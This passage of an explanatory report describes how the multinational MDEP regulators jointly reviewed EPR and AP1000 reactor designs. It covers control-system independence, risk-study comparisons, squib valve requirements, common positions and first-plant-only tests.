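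Meanwhile, STUK and ASN gave the subgroup parts of the detailed design, which the American and British regulators had not yet seen. The NRC shared its interim guidance on keeping data links independent. The British explained how statistical testing of software could support a reliability figure, and a STUK contractor showed a modelling tool that had already found problems in the requirements and specifications for the Olkiluoto software. The subgroup also identified a possible "single failure" problem. Safety systems must still work if any one component breaks, and apparently one failure could have stopped them. Areva changed the design as a result. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 report presented this as a direct result of MDEP but didn't describe the fault.

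On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly announced, in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), that their separate assessments had raised "broadly similar" issues. The original design did not comply with the principle of independence, because the control and safety systems had "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity". Areva and the licensees had agreed to change the architecture, and each regulator would review the changes proposed to it.

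The three regulators expected similar solutions but not necessarily identical ones, because licensees and national rules differed. They said countries might, for example, choose different backups for safety systems. They also said the solutions would lead to equivalent high levels of safety "in all cases", but this could only be an intention, since they had not yet reviewed the changes.

Three members of the subgroup, rather than MDEP itself, issued the statement after a meeting of ASN's advisory committee. The American, Chinese and Canadian regulators did not sign. Areva replied the same day in *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009). It described the questions as part of the normal dialogue with regulators, and said that nobody had called the reactor's safety into question and that it was making the adaptations necessary "to meet local standards". That was a weak description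 of the problem, because three regulators working under different national rules had found the same fault and judged it against a principle they all shared. But Areva was right that local standards would affect the remedy.

### Three regulators, three remedies

| Plant or design | What the regulator accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | A separate hardware backup in addition to the digital systems | STUK approved the overall architecture in April 2014 but asked for more analysis of failures |
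| Flamanville 3, France | A copy of some of SPPA-T2000's protective functions on Teleperm XS | ASN lifted its reservations in April 2012, subject to a review of the detailed design before commissioning |
| UK EPR (generic design) | A non-computerised safety system, one-way communication, displays and manual controls of the highest class, and lower reliability claims | HSE closed its formal issue in 2010 but kept some actions open |

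In France the argument was mostly about whether the industrial platform was good enough. IRSN (2010) found that EDF had made a considerable effort to show that the platform met the requirements. This had increased confidence in the design but had not fully succeeded by ASN's deadline. IRSN would accept the platform for the protective functions if a system that met nuclear requirements backed it up. In July 2010 ASN asked EDF for such a change (ASN, 2010). EDF's answer, which the French called the "hard core", put some of the protective functions on Teleperm XS as well. On 16 June 2011 ASN's advisory committee considered the advantages and drawbacks of adding the hard core to the architecture, among other subjects (ASN, 2011).

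Britain went further. HSE had doubts about each platform's figures, but it also worried that both computer systems could fail together, in which case a copy of some functions on the other platform wouldn't, by itself, help much. EDF and Areva therefore added a safety system that did not use computers, and all networked communication between the control and safety systems was to run one way, from the most important systems to the rest. They also agreed to build the important control systems to a higher class than before, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. The new safety system was still mostly a concept, and in 2011 ONR formally asked for its design information in *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*.

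Finland had raised the problem first and was the last of the three to approve a solution. When HSE closed its issue in 2010, an Areva executive said that Finland had validated the architecture that spring. He was probably thinking of a review in which STUK expected the plans to need "no notable change", but World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* reported that STUK had asked for more details in the same review. STUK approved the overall design in April 2014, when the plant was about seven years behind schedule (Dalton 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*). Even then, it wanted more evidence that the digital and backup systems were independent of each other.

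In its report for 2010, the Nuclear Energy Agency wrote that every EPR now had a backup system, either to cope with a common failure of the main safety systems or to make up for some systems' unproven qualification. The British and French cases fit these reasons. The regulators did not publish a comparison of the backups' reliability, so the equivalence they had promised in 2009 rests on each regulator's own judgement. When ASN (2012) announced that it was satisfied, it mentioned that it had presented its conclusions to an MDEP meeting that January, where the American, British and Finnish regulators had said they would continue their own technical analysis.

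The whole subgroup, including the Americans, Canadians and Chinese, had meanwhile agreed on a common position in December 2010. The regulators repeated the finding on independence and recommended general guidance on simplicity, which had no objective definition, and on the small digital devices that manufacturers now build into circuit breakers and diesel generators. They reported no significant problem with Teleperm XS, though they had examined it "to various levels of detail".

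A revised version followed in May 2020, with support from China, Finland, France, Sweden and Britain. Every EPR had acquired a backup ten years earlier, but the revision adds a warning that an extra system doesn't always make a plant safer. According to MDEP, experience shows that faults which disable several safety systems at once come mainly from mistakes in maintenance or calibration, not from the design, and an extra system means more to maintain and calibrate.

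The regulators also became less ambitious about standardisation. In 2010 they wrote that they would, as far as possible, "coordinate regulatory decisions to support standardization" of the control system. In the 2020 version they wrote only that they had communicated to identify the causes of the differences.

### Comparing four estimates of the same risk

Another subgroup asked whether the four main versions of the EPR were equally safe, as far as calculation could show. Engineers answer this kind of question with a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), the method that Americans call probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each would occur in a year. For each event they then work through what could follow. A pump starts or fails to start, and an operator opens a valve in time or does not. Every step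 has a probability, taken from equipment records or from estimates of human error. The sequences that end with a damaged core add up to the probability of core damage once the event has happened. The sum over all events is the core damage frequency:

core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of event × probability of core damage after the event)

The figure of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year quoted for the EPR is one such number. Two countries can get different numbers for identical plants if they assume different frequencies or different chances of a pump failing.

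Specialists from Finland, France, Britain and the US began the comparison in 2012, although the subgroup had planned to finish a preliminary one by the end of 2011. They used design documents from 2010 for Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3, from 2011 and 2012 for the British EPR, and from 2013 for the American one. To limit the work, they chose four starting events that together test most of the safety functions. *Insights from PSA Comparison in Evaluation of EPR Designs* (Julin, Lehto and colleagues, 2014) reported that the overall core damage frequencies were "fairly similar", but that the contributions to them were not identical.

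| Starting event | Differences in the plant or its operation | Differences in data or modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized leak of cooling water | None clearly established | The British and American studies took the frequency of such leaks from an American report, the Finnish and French ones from French and German studies |
| Loss of outside electricity | In the American version, the diesels for a total blackout also supply a system that adds water to the cooling circuit | Different detail on ventilation and batteries, and different treatment of control-system failures |
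| Broken steam generator tube | Olkiluoto 3 isolates the damaged steam generator automatically within 10 minutes, the others after about 60 | The American study left out a break of two tubes, and only the American and French ones included a break of many (ten in the model) |
| Loss of the cooling chain, which carries heat away from safety equipment | Olkiluoto 3 has additional heat exchangers for room cooling, and the American version needs two power supplies to switch certain valves | The Finnish study treated the event as one group, the British one split it into seven |

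The leak is the clearest example of a difference that had little to do with the reactor. All four studies had a similar sequence of events and a similar probability of core damage once the leak had happened. But they assumed significantly different frequencies for the leak, because their analysts used statistics from different sources.

The plants themselves would respond differently to a broken tube. Olkiluoto 3, which STUK regulates, isolates the leak quickly to release as little steam as possible to the environment. This may be why it also had clearly the lowest core damage frequency for a break of two tubes, though Julin and colleagues did not make that connection. For a break of one tube, all four results were quite similar.

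Some differences between the plants had little effect on the risk. Unlike the others, Olkiluoto 3 can't cool its main pumps' seals from both halves of the cooling system, but the specialists found that adding this feature would not significantly change the risk. In other cases they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the plants or from the models. The British study differed from the others on what operators would have to do if the first stage of cooling failed after a leak, and the specialists listed modelling assumptions as the likely cause, followed by a question mark. They also put question marks after their explanations for several differences concerning the loss of electricity.

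From what the group could establish, most of the differences came from data, modelling and the stage each project had reached, and fewer from the plants themselves. Nobody has put a percentage on this, and the group didn't have enough information to do so. The largest uncertainty was in the control systems. The four studies modelled them quite differently, and some regulators were still reviewing how to count software failures and false signals. In 2014 the detailed design of the Finnish control system wasn't finished, so the Finnish risk study could not be final either.

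The similar totals are also less reassuring than they look, because all four studies assumed that the main emergency diesels and the separate blackout diesels would never all fail from the same cause. Some of the most important results depended on this assumption. If it is wrong, all four estimates are too low, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

### Risk studies that regulators could not pass on

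Although regulators from all four countries took part, Julin and colleagues repeatedly noted that they lacked the information for a detailed comparison, for example on ventilation systems and on how each study modelled common failures. A full risk study contains design details that vendors and licensees treat as commercial secrets or as confidential, and according to MDEP it "proved too difficult" to distribute them even inside the programme. The subgroup could make only partial use of MDEP's library.

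The specialists got round this by inviting the vendors and licence applicants to discuss selected topics, and with the companies' approval they could use some of the detailed material. In 2014 the vendors promised more. MDEP's rules on confidential documents could not force a company to share one, so the companies had considerable influence over how detailed the comparison could be.

The full report appeared only in November 2017, as a "limited" comparison. Most of the work dated from a few years earlier, so the report did not cover the latest changes to the designs or the risk models. It also added Taishan, but only for control systems, ventilation and fuel pool cooling.

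### Pipe breaks, hydrogen and radioactive water

The group's other technical reports were narrower. One dealt with the sudden, complete break of a main coolant pipe, which engineers call a 2A break because water escapes from both broken ends, doubling the pipe's cross-sectional area. The regulators described how a generic EPR would respond and how the companies had treated the accident in their safety cases.

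Another report covered hydrogen, which a melting core produces in large amounts and which can explode. The EPR has passive autocatalytic recombiners, which turn hydrogen and oxygen into water without needing electricity. The report set out what the national versions' hydrogen controls had in common and where they differed.

In a 2015 report, the regulators compared how much radioactive material each project assumed would be in the cooling water, a figure that designers use to plan shielding, among other things. They traced the differences mainly to historical practice, the operating data available in each country and the methods used, rather than to the reactors. The comparison of risk studies had a similar result, and it seems that specialists in several fields found that calculation practices varied more than the reactor did.

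### The limits that the group itself reported

The group's members were at different stages of their reviews. A regulator that had already approved a system could say a great deal about it, but one still negotiating with the vendor had to be careful, and some had not yet looked at the subject. This limited what they could discuss and publish, and some reports needed caveats for countries whose reviews were less advanced. As late as 2020, the British regulator had not been able to review the application software for Teleperm XS. But the difference in timing also made the Finnish backup useful to HSE. If all the members had started at the same time, they would have had fewer finished answers to share.

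As elsewhere in MDEP, national work came first and staff were short, so the group learned to plan only what it could finish. It also held some meetings in the countries where a topic was most pressing, so that local specialists could attend.

National rules also limited agreement. When the members could not agree on a common position, or could agree only on a very general one, they wrote a technical report explaining why they differed. The European regulators found it slightly easier to agree because they already worked together in other bodies.

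The group was a better way for regulators to share progress and problems at each EPR site than bilateral contacts would have been. A licensee can't tell its own regulator about other companies' EPR projects, so without MDEP a regulator would have had trouble following them. By the end, much of what the regulators wanted to discuss concerned reactors already in operation, such as the two at Taishan, where fuel damage later became a concern. Operating experience was outside MDEP's remit, and the members asked to continue this work elsewhere in the NEA when the group closed in 2021.

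## Common positions: how they were agreed and what force they had

When regulators in a working group agreed on a technical question, they could publish their shared view as a common position. MDEP published 39 common positions and produced 43 technical reports between 2006 and 2021, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Programme to review new reactor designs enters new phase* (2021). Technical reports compared designs, methods or national requirements, or collected experience, and did not require agreement on what should be done. The AP1000 group wrote three common positions and six technical reports. It shared one of the reports, a compilation of questions and answers between the American and Chinese regulators, only with its own members. MDEP continued to publish both kinds of document after 2021.

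The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Common positions* describes two types of position. A design-specific position concerned one reactor and came from the group reviewing it. It recorded the members' views on an important safety subject at a given time in their reviews, and could express either concern or satisfaction. A generic position applied to any reactor and usually came from one of the issue-specific groups. It was meant to help future reviews by stressing or extending an existing standard or by recommending something new. Either type could be addressed to regulators, licence applicants, or both. The Steering Technical Committee also wrote some positions, including one on tests done only at the first plant of a design.

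### From a topic to a published text

The working groups took their subjects mostly from the reviews their members were doing at the time. The AP1000 group started with squib valves, the building that shields the reactor, and the mechanisms that hold the control rods. A subgroup presented a draft on the valves 13 months after the group's first meeting, and the final text is dated 3 December 2010. The group produced no separate position or technical report on the other two subjects, judging by the list of products in MDEP's *AP1000 Working Group Closure Report* (2021).

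Before drafting, the specialists compared the requirements of the participating countries with industry standards and IAEA documents. The Steering Technical Committee then had to approve each group's final draft. The AP1000 group finalised one position in June 2016, which came out three months later, and another in May 2018, which came out five months later. A published position stayed valid until the group updated or archived it.

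By 2012 the form for a common position also listed the countries that had taken part in the discussions, those that supported the text, those that had no objection and those that disagreed, and stated whether the text was compatible with IAEA documents. The "no objection" category presumably let regulators that had not studied a subject stand aside without blocking the others. A serious dispute was more likely to prevent a position than to appear in this record, because groups that could not agree usually wrote a technical report instead.

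Sometimes a group dropped a planned position because it would have come too late to be useful. In December 2019 the AP1000 group decided not to write one on debris, which can clog the strainers that filter cooling water after a pipe break. Most members were far along with the design by then, and the AP1000 contains little of the fibrous material that makes clogging worse.

### What a position could not require

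The digital control group's positions "are not legally binding" and create no additional obligations for regulators or licensees, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on the Relational Structure of the Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2016). They are guidelines, recommendations or assessments that the participants think worth highlighting in safety reviews. A country that wants to apply one does so through its own regulatory process, for example by changing its guidance or putting a condition in a licence.

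Support for this 2016 report also could not amount to a commitment, because the listed supporters included technical support organisations as well as regulators. The supporter listed for France was IRSN, which did not license reactors.

A common position could still help a regulator argue with a company. MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report* credits common positions with making national regulators more credible and giving them more leverage to get safety improvements. This is plausible, because a company can more easily dismiss a demand as a local peculiarity when it comes from one regulator than when four have signed it. But this is the programme's own judgement, and outsiders cannot easily check it because companies rarely say why they gave way.

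### The AP1000's explosive valves

The AP1000 group's first position was on squib valves, and three regulators followed it up in detail. The AP1000's gravity-fed cooling works only when the pressure in the reactor has fallen far enough. The plant lowers the pressure in four stages. Ordinary motor-operated valves, running on direct current, open for the first three, and four squib valves with a nominal bore of 14 inches (350 mm) open for the last. Another eight squib valves, with a nominal bore of 8 inches (200 mm), control the flow of cooling water. Four let water flow in from the tank above the core, and the other four later let it return from the bottom of the building so that it can keep circulating.

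In normal operation a squib valve is a sealed pipe. A machined metal barrier, called the shear cap, closes the end, so nothing can leak past it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) sets out how it opens:

1. An electric signal heats a thin wire, which ignites a small charge called the initiator.
2. The initiator sets off a larger charge, and the hot gas builds up above a piston.
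3. The pressure breaks a bolt that has been holding the piston up.
4. The piston drives down and shears off the cap (the 8-inch valves have two), and the water can flow.

The valve has few moving parts and needs no motor, but after it fires it has to be refurbished before it can be used again. Operators therefore can't test it by opening and closing it, as they would an ordinary valve.

The valve also has to open when needed and stay shut otherwise. If it fails to open in an accident, the core may not get enough water. If the pressure-relief valves open when nothing is wrong, they cause a loss of coolant. A device that physically blocks the explosive until it is needed would make accidental firing less likely, but it would add another part that could fail in an accident. Westinghouse left such devices out, and the British regulator asked it to justify that choice.

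Boiling water reactors had used small squib valves for years, in a backup system that injects neutron-absorbing liquid. The AP1000's valves were larger and more complex, and eight of the twelve formed part of the boundary that keeps the reactor's coolant in. In MDEP's *The Design and Use of Explosive-Actuated (Squib) Valves in Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), the American, British, Canadian and Chinese regulators wrote that they were developing principles "in the absence of regulatory experience with valves of this type". They expected designers to:

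1. evaluate the reasons for using a squib valve instead of another type
2. identify what the valve must do for safety
3. classify those functions by importance
4. determine the conditions it must withstand, such as heat and radiation
5. specify the codes and standards it must meet
6. analyse how each part could fail and with what effect
7. establish a testing process that supports the required reliability
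8. establish how long the valve and its charge remain usable, including in storage and after an accident
9. determine how to examine, maintain, inspect and test it

A table followed with 33 examples of supporting information, including evidence that the bolt breaks at the right load and periodic checks for boron crystals. The regulators noted that only the body responsible for the design could draw up a complete list. They wanted the probability of accidental opening to be "sufficiently low" to meet the safety criteria, which each country would interpret by its own rules, but they did not set a figure for reliability.

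It's hard to tell whether the position changed the valves. Westinghouse had given the British regulator its prototype test report and qualification test plans before December 2010, according to Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-ME-01*, and a careful engineer would follow the nine principles anyway. The principles probably mattered more to the regulators, who now had a shared list of what to look for in a component none of them had reviewed before.

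### What the Americans and the Chinese did with it

MDEP's *Technical Report on AP1000 Squib Valves Design, Construction, Qualification, and Testing Experience* (2018) records that the members applied the ideas in the position to their own reviews, though their methods differed.

The American code for operating nuclear plants, written by the engineering society ASME, had only limited rules on squib valves, suited to small ones. The NRC therefore made inspection and testing a legal duty through a condition in the combined licences for AP1000 plants, beginning with Vogtle in Georgia in February 2012. Before start-up, the licensee must test-fire at least 20 percent of the explosive charges, and if one fails, it must discard every charge from the same batch. It must examine each valve every two years and take each one apart at least once every ten years.

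ASME then added provisions consistent with this condition to the 2012 edition of its code, and the NRC later made that edition part of its regulations. The rules had moved from particular licences into an industry code that other countries also use. This gave them a wider reach than the common position could have, though the position may have helped prepare for the change.

In China, where the first AP1000s were being built, the regulator, the NNSA, followed the factory tests. Its inspectors watched an 8-inch valve fail two immersion tests, which left water inside it. Westinghouse and the manufacturer replaced a seal, improved the sealing surface of the shear cap and changed how workers tightened the valve, and the third test succeeded. In another test, the charge of a 14-inch valve misfired and the valve stayed shut. The distribution of particle sizes in the explosive powder caused the misfire,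 so the manufacturer had to change how it made the powder. The NNSA also found that some electrical parts would last 20 years, not the required 60, and the licensees promised a maintenance plan to deal with this.

These failures are a good argument for having asked about testing early, since reading a design document would probably not have revealed the problem with the powder.

### Why the British question stayed open until 2017

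Britain had supported the common position in December 2010. Eleven months later, at the end of its main assessment, ONR opened a formal issue on the same valves. The two actions were consistent, because the regulators had agreed on what a designer should be able to show and ONR found that Westinghouse hadn't yet shown it. The valve design was still largely conceptual, and the company had provided limited evidence for choosing it. ONR's seven demands covered many of the same points as the nine principles.

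| Principle agreed in 2010 | ONR's demand in 2011 | Outcome in March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare squib valves with other types | Show that choosing them reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable | Accepted. Westinghouse had considered eight types of valve and studied three further |
| Support the required reliability with tests | Show that the test data are relevant and sufficient | Accepted at this stage, but a future licensee must show that the explosive parts are as reliable as claimed |
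| Decide how to inspect and test the valves | Specify a regime suited to a 60-year design life | Accepted at this stage, but a future licensee must develop the regime and be able to detect ageing of the initiators |

Most of the delay came not from the valves but from Westinghouse pausing the British assessment in 2011, with 51 issues open, and returning to them in 2014. By then it had designed, built and tested the valves, so ONR could assess them. ONR closed the issue in March 2017 but left six findings for whoever might build the reactor. The British AP1000 projects were cancelled soon afterwards, so there was no licensee to take up the findings.

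Some of the findings concern details that regulators could hardly have foreseen when they agreed the common position. Maintenance staff check the initiator's wire by passing a small current through it. Westinghouse's safety case allowed test equipment to supply up to 0.5 amperes, although its own specification for the part limited the test to 0.01 amperes. ONR thought the higher limit was not as low as reasonably practicable. Westinghouse had also ruled that a charge dropped from more than about half an inch must go back to the supplier. When ONR asked how it had chosen that height, the company could not provide a suitable explanation.

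ONR also questioned a number that American practice relied on. The safety case proposed to replace 20 percent of the actuators, the units that contain the charges, at each refuelling shutdown. ONR found that nobody had shown that 20 percent was enough to support the claimed reliability. With twelve valves, 20 percent is about three charges. If one charge in five were a dud, all three would still fire in a test with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the test would miss a very serious problem about half of the time. Factory tests and results from other plants add evidence, but ONR wasn't satisfied with the factory sample sizes either. It suggested starting with large samples and reducing them once the evidence allowed, and it wanted the licensee to take international experience into account.

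ONR did use foreign work. Its inspector discussed the explosive materials, manufacturing and testing with NRC staff, and wrote that what they told him had informed his assessment. He added that the NRC's acceptance of the design "has not influenced my judgement". He thus treated the NRC's information as evidence, but not its approval. He was also concerned that the narrow gap between the two shear caps of an 8-inch valve would make them hard to inspect visually. He was satisfied because the ASME code required operators to remove and dismantle valves regularly. He therefore relied on American rules, but only after working out for himself why they were sufficient.

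The group later took up the British findings. Several of the 23 lessons at the end of its 2018 report closely match ONR's concerns, including the number of charges to test, suitable test equipment, the ageing of initiators and the height from which a charge can safely fall. Regulators elsewhere can now read these concerns without going through ONR's 82-page assessment. ONR had also judged the same valve design that Westinghouse offered in other countries, so the valves stayed standard, unlike the EPR's control system.

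### Thirteen positions on digital control

The digital control group worked in a field where regulations can go out of date soon after they are written. By October 2016 it had listed thirteen positions, though the last, on equipment that starts without a command, was still in development. The first concerned a software fault that disables several safety systems at once. Others covered the software tools used to write safety programs, testing before and after installation, automatic self-testing, and security measures that might interfere with safety functions. Two dealt with simplicity in design and the small digital devices inside pumps and breakers, the subjects on which the EPR group had wanted general guidance.

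MDEP's *Common Position on Principle on Data Communication Independence* (2012) is short enough to go through. A reactor's protection system normally consists of several separate copies, called divisions, so that the others can still act if one fails. They may need to exchange data, but then an error in one could spread. The regulators agreed on four points:

- A communication failure in one division should not harm another. One acceptable method is to broadcast, meaning that the sender puts data in a designated memory area and the others read it there without replying. The regulators would prohibit a central hub that carries the messages of several divisions over a single channel.
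- Data should flow from more important systems to less important ones. The reverse is acceptable only if it has a demonstrable safety benefit and the applicant proves that it can't impair the more important functions. Better reliability alone is not a sufficient reason.
- If both a safety system and an ordinary one can operate the same device, nothing outside the safety function's own division may interrupt a safety action. The mechanism that decides which command wins counts as a safety function itself.
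- A safety computer should not have to wait for a reply from another computer or let a message interrupt its work. Memory buffers should stand between it and the network.

The second point addresses in general terms the problem that three regulators found in the EPR in 2009. It places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to send data to a system of a higher safety class.

All twelve participating countries supported the text, but India added a footnote. Indian regulations did not allow safety functions to use data from a lower-class system at all, so the exception in the second point did not apply there. Because the position was not binding, India could support it and keep its stricter rule, while the others kept their exception. A vendor who saw India among the supporters but skipped the footnote would wrongly conclude that India allowed the exception.

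The regulators drew on American and international industry standards published between 2001 and 2010, and on interim guidance that the NRC had revised in 2009. By 2016 the group had matched eleven of its positions to clauses in standards of the IEEE, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the IAEA. These matches show that the texts agree, but not whether the positions influenced the standards or the reverse. For data communication, the standards existed before the position.

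When the group's work moved to another NEA committee in 2017, the successor group covered operating reactors as well as new ones. It wrote "consensus positions", and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Working Group on Digital Instrumentation and Control (WGDIC)* states that these were not meant to replace the standards organisations' guidance. The successor group has since finished its work.

### Lessons from Fukushima

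In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Regulators had to ask whether the designs they were reviewing could withstand a similar event. MDEP produced one generic position on the lessons and six on specific designs, apparently one for each design group.

The AP1000 group first discussed the accident two months later, at its May 2011 meeting in Bootle, and Westinghouse gave a presentation on it in July 2012. A final draft was ready for discussion in September 2014, but the group did not finalise it until June 2016. MDEP published the text that September. The regulators described their "common preliminary approaches" to possible improvements in five areas: safety improvements in new reactors, external hazards such as earthquakes and floods, used-fuel pools, features that help in an emergency, and ways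 to limit an accident that has begun.

The first Chinese AP1000s were already under construction when the group visited the site in September 2012, and national regulators could not wait five years for a joint text before deciding what to ask of their own licensees. The position is probably best understood as a record of approaches that had become similar, useful mainly to countries that came to the AP1000 later, such as India, which joined the group in 2017.

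### Comparing engineering codes

The Codes and Standards Working Group had perhaps the hardest subject. An engineering code for pressure vessels specifies how much stress the steel may bear and what to check during manufacture. Countries with their own nuclear industries developed different codes. American designers normally use ASME's, and French designers use RCC-M, so a company that sells the same vessel in both markets may have to justify it twice. A single code would have solved this, and the industry wanted more uniform requirements, but the regulators had already decided in 2007 that common requirements could not be achieved in the short term.

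Even with experience, MDEP still held that the way to make progress was to reduce differences gradually in particular areas, rather than make all requirements and practices identical or write one code for every country. The group therefore compared codes so that regulators could understand where the codes differed and why. A regulator can then ask whether a vessel built to a foreign code is as safe as one built to its own, and concentrate on the differences that matter. Similarly, under the squib valve position, the parts of the valve that hold back pressure were to satisfy "recognised nuclear design codes", with ASME's given only as an example.

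This caution is reasonable. The rules in a code depend on one another, because a designer can safely allow higher stress if the steel is better or the inspections are stricter. Combining rules from several codes could therefore produce a result less safe than any of them. Changing a code would also affect factories and existing plants that rely on it. A standard that suits one legal system may not fit another. The NRC could write the interval for dismantling squib valves into a licence, while in Britain the licensee must do what is reasonably practicable, whatever a code says.

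Agreement was easier at a more general level. A sub-committee of the Steering Technical Committee worked on safety goals, and the committee issued a position paper proposing a hierarchy of one overall goal with high-level goals beneath it, from which regulators can develop targets for different kinds of reactor. The hierarchy covers normal operation and accidents over the whole life of a plant. A country could accept it without changing its technical rules, but it doesn't settle details such as how thick a pipe must be.

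The AP1000 group ran into the same problem with national regulations in general. Some countries' rules let companies choose how to meet a requirement, while others prescribed a method. According to MDEP, the group dealt with this through patience and detailed explanation. The members came to understand one another's rules, but in many cases the design still had to change from one country to the next.

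## Tests and factory inspections used by more than one country

Regulators can use test results and factory inspections from other countries without first agreeing on common rules, and MDEP worked out procedures for both. Measurements of how the parts inside a reactor in China vibrate may also hold for an identical reactor in the US state of Georgia. A fault that American inspectors find in a French tube factory concerns every country that buys the tubes.

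### Tests that only the first plant does

Before a new reactor goes into service, the licensee runs a long programme of commissioning tests. Most of them check that plant's own equipment for faults, so every plant needs them. A few measure features of the design itself, such as how well water circulates through a new kind of cooling system when the pumps are off. Repeating these at an identical plant would add little information.

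MDEP's *Common Position addressing First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT)* (2018) calls a test "first-of-a-kind" if it tries out a new feature and nobody has done it before, even in a factory. It becomes a first-plant-only test if later plants skip it and rely on the first plant's result.

At a workshop in China in June 2013, the EPR owners' group, made up of Areva, the licensees and interested electricity companies, proposed to regulators that some tests be done only once. Its reasons, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT) Considered for EPR* (2018), were that some tests need special instruments, some put severe loads on the plant, and some take a long time because operators must repeat them in many configurations. That November the owners asked for a common position. MDEP's EPR group asked its members what they would require and had a draft ready in early 2016. By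 then the groups on other reactors had noticed that it would suit their designs too, so MDEP published it in May 2016 as a position for all of them.

The 2018 version has 21 preconditions. These are the ones that matter most:

- The licensee of the later plant must show that no difference in design, manufacture, installation, operating conditions or codes affects the result.
- Quality assurance at the first plant, including the calibration of instruments, must be adequate by the standards of the country that will use the result.
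- The later licensee must have access to all the data it needs, for as long as its own country's rules require, and must give its regulator the test documents and a justification.
- The later licensee and its regulator must have a chance to watch the test.
- If the test concerns a critical safety function, such as keeping water in the cooling circuit, an independent panel of experts must oversee it and report on whether the result applies elsewhere.
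- Every plant must still do the tests that would reveal mistakes in manufacturing or installing its own equipment.

A licensee that meets all 21 may take credit for the test in any country of the design group, though each regulator can still refuse.

A project that starts after the test can't send anyone to watch it, so MDEP asks the project's licensee to compensate with especially good access to data and records. According to the position, such a project also can't meet the condition on testing its own equipment. This is probably a mistake, because any plant can do that.

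### Nine AP1000 tests done in China

Westinghouse's design documents name nine tests of this kind for the AP1000, seven for the first plant only and two for the first three plants. Sanmen 1 did all nine, and Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 repeated the two required for the first three plants. Southern Nuclear, the licensee of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had planned to do the tests too. Late in the process, it asked the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead, in four applications between August 2018 and July 2019. The NRC agreed to all four, each after five to six months, according to MDEP's *Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position on FPOT for AP1000* (2021).

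| Test | What it shows | Plants that must do it | NRC accepted the Chinese result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration of the parts inside the reactor vessel | Whether flowing water shakes them too much | First | January 2019 |
| Heating of the water storage tank | How heat spreads through the tank that absorbs it from the reactor | First | January 2019 |
| Core make-up tanks | Whether they deliver borated water to the cooling circuit in an emergency | First three | January 2019 |
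| Pressure relief | Whether the first three stages of valves work, and how hard the discharge pushes on the tank wall | First three | October 2019 |
| Natural circulation through the emergency heat exchanger | Flow and temperatures | First | December 2019 |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | Temperatures at the vessel's inlet and outlet | First | December 2019 |
| Misaligned control rod | Whether the instruments notice a rod that is out of place | First | December 2019 |
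| Load following | Whether the plant can vary its output over a day | First | December 2019 |
| Pipe to the pressuriser, the vessel that controls pressure | Temperatures along the pipe and how far it moves | First | January 2020 |

The two natural circulation tests can easily be justified as one-time tests, because they are meant to supply data for the operators' training simulator. Skipping the core make-up tank test at a later plant requires a stronger safety case, because that plant would need the tanks in an accident.

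### One heat-up fewer

Five of the nine tests belong to hot functional testing, in which the licensee brings the plant to its operating temperature and pressure before loading fuel. The AP1000 goes through seven temperature plateaus. A plant normally needs one cycle of heating up and cooling down, but the first three plants need an extra cycle to fit in the special tests, according to MDEP's *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021). At Sanmen 1, the first cycle included the vibration measurements and the monitoring of the pressuriser pipe, and the second included the tests of the core make-up tanks and the relief valves.

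Sanmen 1, Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 therefore needed two cycles each, and Haiyang 2, as the fourth unit, should have needed one, for a total of seven. If the NRC had counted only American plants, Vogtle 3 and 4 would have been the first and second, and would presumably have needed two cycles each, bringing the total for all six reactors to 11. With the Chinese results counted, Vogtle 3 and 4 should need one each, which lowers the total to nine.

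MDEP expects "significant" savings in cost and time from this but gives no figure. A reactor that avoids the special tests may also keep more margin in its components, because the tests put the cooling system through severe changes of temperature and pressure. However, the licensee has to spend engineering time proving that the Chinese results are representative.

Vogtle also learned from problems in China, which may have helped it as much as skipping tests did. Some of the relief valves at Sanmen 1 did not work as expected, and Westinghouse modified them. Shielding material inside the containment performed badly in the hot tests, so Westinghouse redesigned it and Vogtle adopted the new design. When Sanmen 1 raised its power, the flow of steam made the control room noisy, and Southern Nuclear got permission to rearrange the steam relief lines at Vogtle while the plant was still under construction.

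Other problems appeared only at the second unit. At Sanmen 2, operators lost power because they followed an incorrect procedure for the battery-backed power supply. A feedwater control also malfunctioned there during a shutdown test, and NRC staff noted this as something to look for at later plants. These problems are a good reason to limit credit to tests of the design and require each plant to do the rest.

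### How the NRC applied the conditions

NRC staff had to be satisfied with the Chinese work as well as with the similarity of the reactors. Southern Nuclear concluded that the Chinese quality assurance rules covered everything the American ones required, and the NRC agreed. The vendor's English test documents took precedence over the Chinese translations. Two Southern Nuclear employees watched tests at Sanmen 2, including the core make-up tank test, and NRC inspectors saw several of the special tests at the site. China's NNSA had a team stationed there and inspected 79 commissioning tests at Sanmen 1 alone. The NRC did not ask for copies of the Chinese test reports, but its staff could read them.

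The American, Chinese and Indian regulators later compared all this with the common position. Of the 21 preconditions, Vogtle had clearly met 11, partly met two and not met three. The other five did not apply, although MDEP also lists one of those five as met. The three failures were:

- No independent panel oversaw the tests. Southern Nuclear decided to use the results only when most of the relevant work in China was over, and American law does not require a panel.
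- The vendor made no statement that later plants could safely skip the tests.
- The NRC did not consider what operators would lose by not performing the tests themselves. The regulators thought that operators get enough practice from their training and the remaining tests.

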